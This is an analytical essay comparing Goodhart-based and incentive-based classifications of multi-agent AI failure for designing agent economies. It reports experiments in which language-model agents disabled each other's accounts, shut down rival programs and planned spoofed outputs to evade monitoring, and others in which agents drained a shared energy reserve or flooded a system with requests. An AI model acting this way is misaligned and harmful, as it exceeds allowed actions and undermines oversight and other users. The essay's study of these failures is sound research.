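# Goodhart-based and incentive-based classifications of multi-agent AI failure: how they correspond and which helps in designing agent economies

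## Proxies, strategic interaction and agent economies

In a multi-agent AI system, several AI agents (programs that pursue an objective with little human supervision) affect one another's results. Such a system can fail even if every agent works as its designer intended. For example, two pricing programs can undercut each other until both owners are bankrupt, or settle on a high price at the buyers' expense.

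*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends Goodhart's law, classifying multi-agent AI failures by how optimizing an imperfect measure goes wrong when other agents act on the same system. (Later writers cite it as 2019, the year the journal version appeared.) *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws on game theory and classifies the failures by the agents' incentives.

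### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern found in past data is likely to break down once someone uses it for control. Most people know the later paraphrase that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made this more exact. It separates the goal, which is what someone wants, from the metric, a measurable stand-in they optimize because they cannot optimize the goal directly. In an online marketplace, the goal might be good value for buyers and the metric the average star rating. Every state *s* of a system has a goal value G(*s*) and a metric value M(*s*). The "regulator", the paper's term for whoever steers the system, cannot act on G, so it picks a threshold *c* and keeps only the states where M(*s*)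 is at least *c*. A higher threshold means more optimization pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when this pressure makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse.

They distinguish four ways this can happen. The market examples below are illustrations, except where a source is named.

The *regressional* variant requires only noise. If M equals G plus a random error, then selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and a positive error. A marketplace that promotes the seller with the best rating after twenty sales will probably promote a good seller who also had good luck, and that seller's next twenty sales will probably look a little worse. Every inexact metric has this effect to some degree, because selecting on the metric also selects for its error.

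In the *extremal* variant, pressure pushes the system into states unlike those in which the relationship was observed. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two mechanisms. In the first, model insufficiency, the regulator fitted a simple approximation to ordinary cases, and the terms it left out dominate at the extremes. A buying agent that learned from mid-priced used cars that quality rises in proportion to price will overpay at the top of the range. In the second, a change of regime, the relationship was correct over the observed range, but a different one holds beyond it. Falling prices are good for buyers until they drop below the sellers' costs. Sellers then start to go bankrupt, and the last one left can charge what it likes.

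The *causal* variant arises when the regulator intervenes instead of selecting. Suppose completed sales correlate with buyer satisfaction, so the marketplace makes orders harder to cancel. Completed sales rise but satisfaction does not, because the intervention changed the metric through a mechanism that does not involve satisfaction. The original correlation may have been real and well understood before the regulator's intervention broke it.

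The *adversarial* variant requires a second agent with different goals. In the simplest model, the regulator's metric is its goal plus some other quantity X, and the second agent, knowing this, favours states in which X and its own goal are both high. If X averages zero, this preference alone gains the agent nothing. But when the regulator keeps only the states with a high metric, it keeps mostly states with a high X, and the agent's preferred states are among them. Manheim gives an example from electricity markets where software sets prices by a known optimization procedure. The owner of a power plant can time its maintenance to move the price, as Enron legally did. A related form, the cobra effect, appears when the regulator pays agents according to the metric. For example, if a marketplace offers a rebate on every completed trade, agents may trade with themselves.

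The 2019 paper rearranges this list. It counts the two extremal mechanisms separately and removes the adversarial variant, which again leaves four failures, all single-agent (regressional, model insufficiency, regime change and causal). It then expands the adversarial variant into five categories of multi-agent failure. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites the original split in its account of how agents exploit proxies.

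Optimizing a metric does not always hurt the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study how the expected value of the goal changes as the threshold on the metric rises without limit. In the benign case, the correlation between metric and goal fades to zero among the selected states, yet the expected goal keeps rising. In the weak case it levels off below its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. The outcome depends heavily on the distribution of extreme errors. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed, and the goal's variance is four times the error's, their formula implies that each extra point on the metric eventually adds about 0.8 of a point to the expected goal. Such a metric is well worth optimizing, even though the shortfall grows by about 0.2 of a point each time. In their strong case, the error is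 prone to very large values, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is low, and the expected goal shrinks towards zero.

An operator would like to know in advance which case applies. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that nobody can locate the breaking point beforehand without a mathematical description of the gap between metric and goal, which developers of general-purpose AI do not have. They also argue, more contestably, that the strong case is plausibly the default under heavy optimization. Their first claim seems to carry over to markets, whose designers hardly know the gap any better.

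### Three types of game and the Pareto frontier

A metric can mislead a regulator even when no other agent is involved. Incentives become relevant when several parties can each gain or lose from what the others do. Game theory describes such a situation by listing each party's payoff for every combination of choices.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) arranges games by how closely the players' payoffs agree. Games of common interest, in which whatever is better for one player is better for all, are at one end. Games of pure conflict, in which one player's gain is always another's loss, are at the other. Mixed-motive games cover the wide range between them. The standard formal version of pure conflict is the constant-sum game, which *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (2022) defines as one where the players' payoffs add up to the same total whatever they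 do.

To see the difference, suppose two AI agents, A and B, book hotels for different users through the same reservation service. Each can send one request or flood the service with duplicates to get ahead in the queue. If both flood it, the service slows down for both. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B sends one request | B floods the service |
| --- | --- | --- |
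| A sends one request | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A floods the service | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by flooding (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), and the same holds for B. So two agents that each look after their own user will both flood the service and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known mixed-motive game.

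An outcome lies on the Pareto frontier if no available alternative would make one player better off without making another worse off. Of the four cells, only the bottom right is off the frontier, because both players would do better in the top left. The two lopsided cells are on it because any change would make the player with 4 worse off. An outcome on the frontier wastes nothing, but it can still be very unfair.

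The same choices become a common-interest game if both agents work for one firm and each receives credit for the combined total. Both then get 6 if neither floods the service, 4 if one does and 2 if both do, so flooding always lowers both agents' payoffs. Hammond and colleagues count a game as common-interest only if the players have identical preferences over outcomes. Two agents that both want the same last room do not meet this condition, however similar their instructions look. Common interest also does not guarantee a good result. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) gives a two-player game with two stable outcomes, one of them worse for both players, and neither player can escape the worse one by changing only its own choice.

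The contest for the last room is constant-sum if the room is worth the same to both agents, because the total value is the same whoever gets it. Every outcome of such a game is on the Pareto frontier, so cooperation can't help one agent without hurting the other. Markets are rarely that simple. Dafoe and colleagues point out that adding a third player to a game of pure conflict usually gives some pair a chance to cooperate, even if only against the third. Two sellers dividing a fixed number of customers are pure rivals only if prices are fixed too. If both can charge more, they share an interest in raising prices at the customers' expense.

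Hammond and colleagues combine this division with the question of whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate, which gives their three types of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

### What an agent economy is and what its operator needs

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for "a set of linked digital markets where AI agents transact with one another", or more plainly, an agent economy. The agents mostly act for people or firms. In one scenario, two personal AI assistants try to book the same accommodation for the same date, bidding and negotiating through a third agent. The assistant that gives way receives virtual currency, which it can spend later on something its user cares about more.

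*Virtual Agent Economies* describes such economies along two dimensions. The first is origin: people may build an agent economy on purpose, or it may emerge as more people use agents. The second is permeability, the extent to which the agent economy and the ordinary economy affect each other. The paper predicts that, without deliberate intervention, the agent economy will be unplanned and highly permeable. High permeability makes failures more harmful, because a crash among trading agents that researchers could safely study in a sealed test market can wipe out people's savings.

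The operator of an agent economy is whoever sets its rules and chooses the measure of its success. In a planned marketplace, this is usually the platform's owner. An unplanned economy may have several partial operators or none, and then it is unclear who could act on much of the advice that follows from either classification.

An operator needs a measure because it cannot inspect the trades. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, and Tomašev and colleagues conclude that real-time human oversight will often be impossible. But the measure quickly becomes a target. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents rewarded in a market's currency may find ways to collect the reward without serving the objective it was meant to promote.

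An operator cannot learn from a measure how agents will respond to the rules, and the same rules can give very different results with different agents. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) simulated a market in which five firms, all run by the same language model, sold one good for 365 days. Each customer compared three firms and bought from the cheapest. When Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, 87% went bankrupt, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and none for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each figure comes from only three runs, or fifteen firms, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but thirteen bankruptcies against none is a large difference under the same rules.

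A rule that looks sensible can also fail because of how the agents behave. When Karten and colleagues let each customer compare five firms instead of three, which should help customers, more than 65% of firms went bankrupt with every model, even after all five had been told to keep prices above cost. *Diagon* (2026), a testbed for markets in which agents trade work, is based on a similar premise, that the market's rules and the agents' configurations jointly shape the outcome, so it lets researchers vary the two separately. Dafoe and colleagues had earlier made the general point that a competent social planner has to understand the interests of the individuals it plans for.

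Knowing the agents is not sufficient either, as *Agent Bazaar* illustrates. Karten and colleagues score their markets by averaging four parts: stability, integrity (few deceptive sales), welfare and profit. They also use the score to train agents, so it is a target in Goodhart's sense. The welfare part is the market's survival rate, and the formula leaves out the prices buyers pay. Five firms that all kept charging the same high price would therefore earn full marks for stability and welfare, and good marks for profit. This is an inference from the formula, and the main problem in their simulations was ruinous undercutting. Still, an operator who watched only the score would not see that buyers were being overcharged.

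Manheim's 2019 classification starts from the measure, whereas the 2025 classification by Hammond and colleagues starts from the agents. Hammond and colleagues call Manheim's paper the work most similar to their own and accept that overoptimization helps explain some of the risks they describe, though not all. Little published work compares the two further, so any detailed mapping has to rely mainly on their definitions. An operator whose market of AI agents is going wrong needs to know what each classification can help them see, and what they would miss by using it alone.

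## Multi-agent failure as overoptimization: Manheim's five categories

An agent can have a sensible metric, optimize it competently and still end up worse off because of what other agents do. Manheim (2019) treats such cases as forms of overoptimization, or optimizing a metric so far that it stops tracking the goal.

### What counts as a failure

Manheim defines a multi-agent optimization failure as a case where the actions of one or more other agents cause an agent that could do well in some circumstances to behave in a way that harms its own outcome. This can happen because the agent's metric no longer matches its goal, as in the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law, or because its actions no longer produce the effects it learned to expect, as in the causal variant.

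The definition is broad in most respects. It covers failures with or without a malicious agent, and the system as a whole doesn't have to fail. For example, a market can run smoothly while one trader loses everything. The agents can be of any type, from a fixed pricing rule to a learning system, as long as they can affect one another. This requirement excludes agents that a developer has sealed off from the world or confined to answering questions.

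It is narrow in one respect, because an agent counts as failing only if the outcome is bad for that agent. If sellers trick a buying agent into overpaying, the buying agent has failed and the sellers have not. Harm to outsiders doesn't count as failure by itself, which is one reason to doubt that collusion fits.

A developer can't rule out such a failure by testing each agent alone, because the cause lies partly in other agents. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result about safety in general by constructing pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but unsafe together. Checking whether such a pair is safe requires examining it as a single, larger agent.

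### Why Manheim considers these failures unavoidable

Manheim starts from the fact that every model simplifies. Machine learning works because a system can approximate most relationships without seeing every possible state. But the approximation becomes unreliable far from the data it was built on, and optimization tends to move a system away from that data.

Other agents make the simplification much more severe. In Manheim's poker example, two-player Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 trillion possible deals, and each further player multiplies the number by roughly a thousand. Adding betting to the two-player game, even with at most three rounds per stage, raises the number of possibilities to about 10^18, comparable to a four-player game without betting. A good player must also work out what an opponent's bets reveal, whether the opponent is bluffing, and how the opponent will read the player's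 own bets. Designers of learning systems often avoid this work by treating other agents as noise or assuming that none of them is hostile.

More computing power would not remove the problem entirely. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an agent that is part of the world must rely on a model small enough to fit inside that world. Manheim's companion post, *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models*, applies this to several agents at once. A complete model of B by A must include B's model of A, which must include A's model of B, and so on. Game theory avoids this regress by assuming perfectly rational players who know each other's objectives, but Manheim says no real agents meet these conditions.

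Manheim infers that control will be imperfect whenever the system is more complex than the model, but this step is weaker than it looks. He relies on a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, often summarized as saying that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out that the original proof covers only good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex. In their repaired version, an observer can always interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but the beliefs may be trivial. So a simple rule can work well in a complicated market if its task is narrow enough.

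The argument is stronger for agents with a wide range of tasks. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. The paper also sets a limit on the model's errors, which shrinks as the agent becomes more capable but is loose for rare events. For example, suppose an agent handles chains of up to 201 sub-goals and succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. If some action leads to a crash 1% of the time, the formula allows the agent's implied estimate to be off by 1.4 percentage points, so the agent could be unaware that the crash is possible.

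Richens and colleagues assume that the environment's rules stay fixed, which may not hold when other agents are learning. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that most AI development makes the same assumption. In the usual formalism, P gives the probability of each next state after each action, whatever strategy the agent follows. Once developers deploy an agent with strategy π, others observe it and adapt, and P becomes P_π, which depends on the strategy. The harder an agent exploits a pattern in past data, the more reason others have to change the behaviour that produced it. Trivedi and colleagues imagine three booking agents that make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' agents respond by overbooking, pricing programs respond to the apparent demand, and restaurants listed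 as fully booked end up with empty tables.

Together these arguments support the conclusion that a general-purpose agent's model will have gaps, that other agents will keep opening new ones, and that strong optimization tends to find them. They do not show that all control must fail. How often this happens and how much harm it does depend on the agents and the market, and Manheim called the failures seen by 2019 minimally disruptive.

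### Accidental steering

Accidental steering occurs when several agents change a system in ways that at least one of them did not anticipate, and this causes one of the single-agent failures. In Manheim's notation, M_i is agent *i*'s metric and G_i is its goal.

His simplest model is group overoptimization. The metric equals the goal up to a boundary value *a*. Beyond it, M_i = M_i(a) − G_i, where M_i(a) is the metric's value at the boundary, so each further point on the metric takes a point off the goal. The agents can cross the boundary together even if none could cross it alone. For example, sellers may get more sales by sending more offers to buyers' assistants, until the total becomes so large that the assistants start blocking offers from everyone.

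The other model, catastrophic threshold failure, makes the role of the group explicit. Each agent controls one variable, x_i, and its metric is simply M_i = x_i. All the agents have the same goal, which depends on the sum of their variables:

- If the sum is at most T, every agent's goal is worth *a* plus the sum.
- If the sum is greater than T, every agent's goal is worth *a* minus the sum.

T is the threshold, and *a* is now a constant baseline. Suppose T is 100 and ten agents each raise their *x* from 8 to 11, one after another. The shared goal then changes as follows.

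| Agents that have moved from 8 to 11 | Sum of all *x* | Shared goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 80 | *a* + 80 |
| 1 | 83 | *a* + 83 |
| 6 | 98 | *a* + 98 |
| 7 | 101 | *a* − 101 |
| 10 | 110 | *a* − 110 |

Every agent's metric has risen by 3, while their shared goal has fallen by 190. The first six moves helped everyone, but the seventh agent made the same move and lowered the shared goal by 199 points. The agents also have to act together to undo the damage. At least four have to go back to 8, because the sum is still 101 if only three do.

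If the agents knew T and could see each other's variables, each could stop at 10 and the group would get the best possible result, *a* + 100. In Manheim's model they can't see each other's variables, and he adds that people often discover such a threshold only when something breaks. The problem gets worse because each agent tends to look for something that nobody else is manipulating yet, where further gains are easiest, so together they push the system in many directions at once. Manheim compares this to academic research, where scientists who compete for publications keep finding new ways to weaken statistical standards.

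*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that comes close to the threshold model. Four copies of a language model acted as electricity users who produced some of their own power and shared an energy reserve. Each was told to keep its own supply going. They could not communicate or see each other's withdrawals. The reserve refilled itself, but more slowly once it had run low. All three model families tested (GPT, Gemini and Grok) preserved the reserve when total demand did not exceed its maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above that rate, the agents' requests averaged 1.21 times the maximum refill rate over the first twelve rounds. Within five to seven rounds, the average reserve had dropped below the level at which it refills fastest, and the same agents later had less power. In Manheim's terms, one could call current supply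 the metric and long-term supply the goal.

It is less clear that poor knowledge of other agents causes such failures. A commenter on *multi agent overoptimization and embedded agent world models* objected that overfishing, one of Manheim's examples of a threshold failure, would happen even if every fleet knew exactly what the others were doing. Each fleet keeps its own catch and bears only part of the loss. The objection is correct for selfish fleets, but not for the threshold model, in which the agents share a goal and full information would be enough to prevent the failure. The energy experiment does not fit either explanation well. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round at 95% of the one before. The language models behaved as if they valued the future much less.

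### Coordination failure

Coordination failure occurs when agents clash although their goals are potentially compatible. Manheim models it as a contest over a fixed resource R. Agent *i* has limited funds f_i and bids c_i for a share of the resource. Its share R_i is its bid divided by the sum of all bids. It can then spend s_n on each use *n* of what it has won, and the utility U depends on both the spending and the resource available for that use. Each agent's goal is the total utility from all the agents' uses, so everyone benefits when anyone uses the resource well. But money spent on bidding is no longer available for using the resource.

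In a small example of how this goes wrong, with illustrative numbers, two agents each have 10 in funds and a project of their own. A project's output is its agent's remaining funds times that agent's share of the resource. Both agents value both projects, but each gives its own three times as much weight as the other's.

If both bid 1, each gets half the resource, has 9 left, and produces 4.5. Each agent's goal is worth 3 × 4.5 + 4.5 = 18. If one agent raises its bid to 2, its share rises to two thirds and its goal is worth 19, while the other's falls to about 14.3. If both bid 2, each again gets half the resource but has only 8 left, and each agent's goal is worth 16.

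Manheim calls this unintended resource contention and compares it to scientists who spend so much effort on winning grants that their research suffers. In a related model, unnecessary resource contention, all agents have the same reward function. In the example, both agents would then give the two projects equal weight. Neither could gain by outbidding the other, but they may still bid against each other because they fail to coordinate. If both bid 5, total output falls from 9 to 5.

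Coordination fails for different reasons in these two examples. The commenter on the companion post described coordination failures as a kind of large-scale prisoner's dilemma, which is true of the example with unequal preferences. Even if both agents understand the situation perfectly, each does better by bidding 2, whichever of the two bids the other makes. When both value the projects equally, a better model of the other agent would solve the problem. Manheim's general diagnosis, that failures come from models that don't fully account for other agents, therefore fits unnecessary contention much better than the unequal case.

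Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a severe case of contention. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested access thirty times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each request was a kind of bid and used up some of the capacity the agents were competing for.

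Manheim writes that coordination can in general be considered impossible, citing Allan Gibbard's 1973 theorem on voting. This overstates the theorem, which shows that any non-dictatorial voting scheme with three or more possible outcomes is open to manipulation. Manheim also cites Elinor Ostrom's work on shared resources and concludes from it that coordination is possible when people notice or anticipate a conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism. This conclusion is more useful to an operator, although Manheim warns that agents can exploit coordination mechanisms too.

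### Adversarial misalignment

The remaining three categories involve an opponent that gains at the expense of a victim. In adversarial misalignment, the victim has an incomplete model of how the opponent can influence the system. The opponent understands the victim well enough to pick out the cases where the victim's model works badly.

Manheim's model of goal poisoning has four parts:

- The victim's goal is G_V = x, the true value of something, such as the quality of a used car.
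- Its metric M_V is X, a noisy reading of *x*. X follows a normal distribution centred on *x*, with a variance σ²(y) that depends on a second quantity, *y*.
- The opponent's goal is G_O = −x, so it wants the victim to end up with a low true value.
- The opponent's metric is M_O = (X, y), which means that it can see both the victim's reading and how unreliable that reading is.

The opponent selects cases in which *y* is large and X is small, meaning cars that look poor and are hard to judge. The victim then buys the one with the highest reading, which is high largely by luck. Suppose that true values across all cars are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If the noise has a variance of 0.25, a car with a reading of 2 has an expected true value of 1.6. If the noise has a variance of 4, the same reading implies an expected true value of only 0.4. The ordinary regressional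 effect would have caused the victim a small loss anyway, and the opponent makes that loss much larger without falsifying anything.

Optimization theft adapts Manheim and Garrabrant's simple adversarial model, in which the opponent gets the victim to do the opponent's work. The victim's metric is its goal plus an irrelevant quantity X, M_V = G_V + X, and the opponent's metric is its own goal times X, M_O = G_O · X. In an example with four equally likely states, the victim's goal is worth 5 in each state.

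| State | X | G_O | M_O = G_O · X | M_V = 5 + X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

The opponent first removes B and C, the states in which its metric is low. That leaves A and D, where its goal still averages zero. The victim then selects for a high M_V and keeps only A, where the opponent gets exactly what it wants. Without the opponent's interference, the victim would have kept A and B, where the opponent's goal also averages zero. Manheim calls the opponent's metric purely parasitic.

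The paper states that M_O and G_O are uncorrelated across all states whatever the mean of X. If X is independent of the opponent's goal, this is true only when the mean is zero, as it is in the table.

The victim in the table loses nothing because its goal is worth 5 in every state. If X varies in size, the victim does lose, because the opponent favours states in which X is far from zero in either direction. The victim's selection then yields more of X and less of its own goal.

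Manheim's examples include chess programs that choose the openings their opponent plays worst, and traders who make real trades to provoke a price movement they can profit from. An agent can learn the model an opponent uses by sending the opponent many queries and studying the answers. Manheim expects agents that model their opponents more accurately to exploit simple agents.

### Input spoofing and filtering

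In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent interferes with the evidence from which the victim learns. The victim receives public data D(x_i|t), a record of events x_i at time t, and builds a model to choose actions that earn a reward, f(x|t). The opponent can corrupt this model by generating events, such as false product reviews or market orders that a trader intends to cancel.

When a victim chooses which data to collect, an opponent can create sources that look especially informative so that the victim seeks them out. Manheim calls this variation active input spoofing.

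Filtering means hiding true evidence, and it works even where faking evidence is impossible. Suppose a marketplace accepts reviews only from confirmed buyers. A seller has 100 customers, of whom 80 are satisfied, and refunds 15 of the others in exchange for posting no review. If everyone else posts a review, 80 of the 85 reviews are positive, and the seller's approval is 94% instead of 80%, even though none of the reviews are false.

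In another experiment, Anthropic measured how well its Claude models cope with false evidence. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so a careful reader could eventually identify the liar. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' routing decisions fell to 0.62, while that of Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 0.85.

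### Goal co-option

In goal co-option, the opponent controls the system on which the victim runs or relies. It can directly rewrite the victim's reward function, intercept and change its outputs, or alter its input data and training labels. In one attack that Manheim cites, changing a limited number of training labels made a classifier much worse. The opponent can also watch the victim and use what it learns for the other kinds of attack. Where computer security is poor, goal co-option may take far less effort than deceiving the victim from outside.

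Agents can do this without hostile instructions. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one piece of software, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon concluded that the others were sabotaging them and retaliated. They disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. One agent also planned to use input spoofing, making its program report the wrong language so that a rival's monitoring would leave it alone.

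Manheim expected more sophisticated agents to set off these failures more often. Anthropic's results only partly support this. Of Mythos 5's 120 runs, 98% ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Together with the scout experiment, this suggests that newer models are better at understanding other agents. But the most capable models often locked their rivals out before agreeing to a truce, which means they could also do harm faster.

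According to Manheim, payments, including those behind cobra effects, can create or magnify any of the five failures. He also expects differences in speed to make victims easier to exploit. Both points apply to agent economies, where agents pay one another constantly and some react much faster than others.

### How complete the list is

Manheim first published the list as a draft on an internet forum in 2018. He intended the five categories to be exhaustive and not to overlap, but wrote that he wasn't sure of either. He had not yet written the toy models, and he could not think of any failure that required three or more parties.

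The published paper calls the list "conceptually complete" but drops the draft's claim that the categories don't overlap. It also moves at least one case to a different category. In the draft, an attacker who finds exploitable quirks in a victim's goal function was an example of goal co-option. The paper calls this optimization theft and places it under adversarial misalignment. The move makes sense, since the attacker never touches the victim's system, but it shows that the boundary was not obvious even to Manheim. The commenter on the companion post thought that both spoofing and goal co-option looked like special cases of adversarial misalignment.

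Manheim's examples mostly involve either an attacker and a victim or several agents that are each harmless alone. He leaves out agents that manipulate others indirectly and groups that coordinate to manipulate a system, and he acknowledges that larger numbers of agents may produce further types of failure. This is a serious gap for an agent economy, since a market may have thousands of participants.

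The list also omits factors that worsen metric failures but aren't metric failures themselves. Manheim's example is a system that predicts crime. The police send more officers where it predicts more crime, so they find more crime there, and the new figures seem to confirm the prediction. The list also excludes failures that don't involve overoptimizing a metric, such as bias learned from training data or a system designed without fairness as a goal.

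*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also criticizes Manheim for considering abstract scenarios without assessing their impact on the wider system. The criticism is accurate, and the omission follows from his definition. His toy models show what happens to the agents' goals and leave out people who are not agents.

### Mitigations and their limits

One group of remedies limits optimization. An agent can settle for a good enough result instead of the best one. A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, ranks the available actions and picks at random from the top portion. Manheim accepts that these methods can stop an agent from exploiting others or overoptimizing by accident, but he considers them ineffective against other agents that set out to exploit the agent using them, and against failures that arise from interaction.

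The threshold model shows why. Ten agents that are each satisfied with 9 produce a total of 90, which is below the threshold, but if two more such agents join, the total rises to 108 and the goal collapses. The limit has to apply to the total, which no single agent controls.

Later work has strengthened the case for limiting optimization, though mainly for single agents. Maier and colleagues conclude that a principled limit is necessary because the breaking point is hidden. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on current performance, however little information is available. Neither result covers how a market operator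 should divide a safe total among competing agents.

Developers can also restrict what an agent can do. Complete isolation would work if the agent could not escape, but an isolated agent cannot trade. Formal safety guarantees are possible where people understand the system very well. Manheim gives the example of self-driving cars, for which the physics of avoiding collisions is essentially known, but nobody understands markets that well.

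The other main remedies are to give agents better goals or to keep a human involved who can notice when something goes wrong. Manheim thinks that human oversight is already infeasible in many systems, and that where it is possible, it will prevent exploitation no better than people can prevent it among themselves. Perfectly aligned goals would not be enough either, because the agents in the threshold model fail even though they all share the right goal.

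Manheim writes that the dynamics behind these failures seem unavoidable as long as agents cannot fully model a world that includes themselves and others, but his conclusion calls the failures "mitigable or avoidable if anticipated". The two statements are compatible if the first is about the whole class of failures and the second about particular cases. For example, an operator who knows of a threshold can enforce a cap on the total, even though there will be other thresholds nobody has found.

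Timing matters because Manheim sees little prospect of stopping these failures once exploitable agents are in wide use, short of recalling the agents. He expects developers to face constant pressure to put performance before safety, and safe systems are unlikely to be as fast as unsafe ones.

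## Multi-agent failure sorted by incentives: miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Developers might all prefer a market where every agent was slower and safer, yet each would still gain by making its own agent faster. The resulting pressure to put performance before safety is hard to describe as a bad metric. Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by incentives of this kind.

The best argument for sorting failures by incentives is that the right remedy depends on them. Suppose an operator lets agents message one another. If they all want the same outcome, one agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow. As Hammond and colleagues point out, the leader then has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. In the hotel-booking game, where each agent looks after its own user, both can promise to send one request and then flood the service anyway. If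 the agents are sellers, messaging may help them agree on a high price. An operator who knows only that a metric has stopped tracking its goal can't tell whether messaging will solve the problem, do nothing or make it worse.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, argues that shared standards and good error handling can reduce miscoordination, but that conflict and collusion will persist, even after safety training, as long as agents benefit from them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, makes a similar division. Its definition of multi-agent risks separates incentives, which can lead to conflict or collusion, from the structure of the system.

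### The decision tree

Hammond and colleagues distinguish their three types by whether cooperation among the agents is desirable and, if it is, how far the agents' objectives agree.

| Is cooperation desirable? | Agents' objectives | Type of failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Identical | Miscoordination |
| Yes | Mixed | Conflict |
| Yes | Opposing | Not applicable |
| No | Any | Collusion |

The third row has no failure because it describes constant-sum games, in which there is no joint gain to miss. A trader in such a game can therefore lose everything through naivety without any of the three failures occurring. In a December 2023 talk on his work with colleagues, Lewis Hammond added that smaller groups of players can still cooperate, a point Dafoe and colleagues had also made.

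Whether cooperation is desirable depends on who is cooperating and on what. A market operator wants a buyer and a seller to cooperate on a trade, but does not want two sellers to cooperate on prices. Anyone using the tree therefore has to go through it separately for each group of agents and each thing they might do together.

### Miscoordination

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. Since they agree on which outcome is best, the failure can be measured by how far the actual outcome falls short of it. Strictly, the agents' preferences must be identical, but Hammond and colleagues also apply the term when preferences are nearly identical. For example, two self-driving cars on the same road each have a small interest in getting ahead and a much larger shared interest in not colliding. In practice, the most likely case is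 a single person or firm deploying several agents on one job.

Agents that work well alone may follow incompatible strategies. In a two-player constant-sum game, a developer can train an agent without knowing its opponent, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. Agents with a common interest have no such guarantee. Driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, but only if everyone drives on the same side. Agents that learn together may also be unable to tell whose action produced a result. Others have too little shared history, or too little time to communicate, to settle on a convention.

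Hammond and colleagues illustrated the problem of incompatible strategies with a small driving experiment, published in 2025 but run on older models. They fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, one on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other on Indian rules, under which they move left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, described a simulated two-lane road with an ambulance approaching from behind. Each driving model then chose a manoeuvre, and a run failed if the two choices blocked the ambulance. Two GPT-3.5 models without this extra training failed in 2 of 40 runs, while the pair trained on different national rules failed in 31 of 40.

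The gap is far too large to be chance, but the researchers made it likely by teaching the two models to move to opposite sides. The experiment shows that preparing each agent well for its own environment can make a pair of them perform worse together. It doesn't show how often this happens in practice, and Hammond and colleagues warn that such a simple set-up may not reflect real driving. In a market, a similar failure could come from a mundane mismatch, such as a firm's purchasing agent treating silence as consent to a delivery date while its warehouse agent treats it as refusal.

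### Conflict

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that is off the Pareto frontier and so wastes a possible gain. They acknowledge that this is broader than the usual meaning, since it covers not only wars and lawsuits but also overfishing and countries that compete by weakening their laws, and no party has to be hostile. Their examples include AI assistants that constantly switch their users to better products. If many assistants moved their users' savings to whichever bank paid the most interest, they could set off a run on the other banks, even though each was only acting in its own user's interest.

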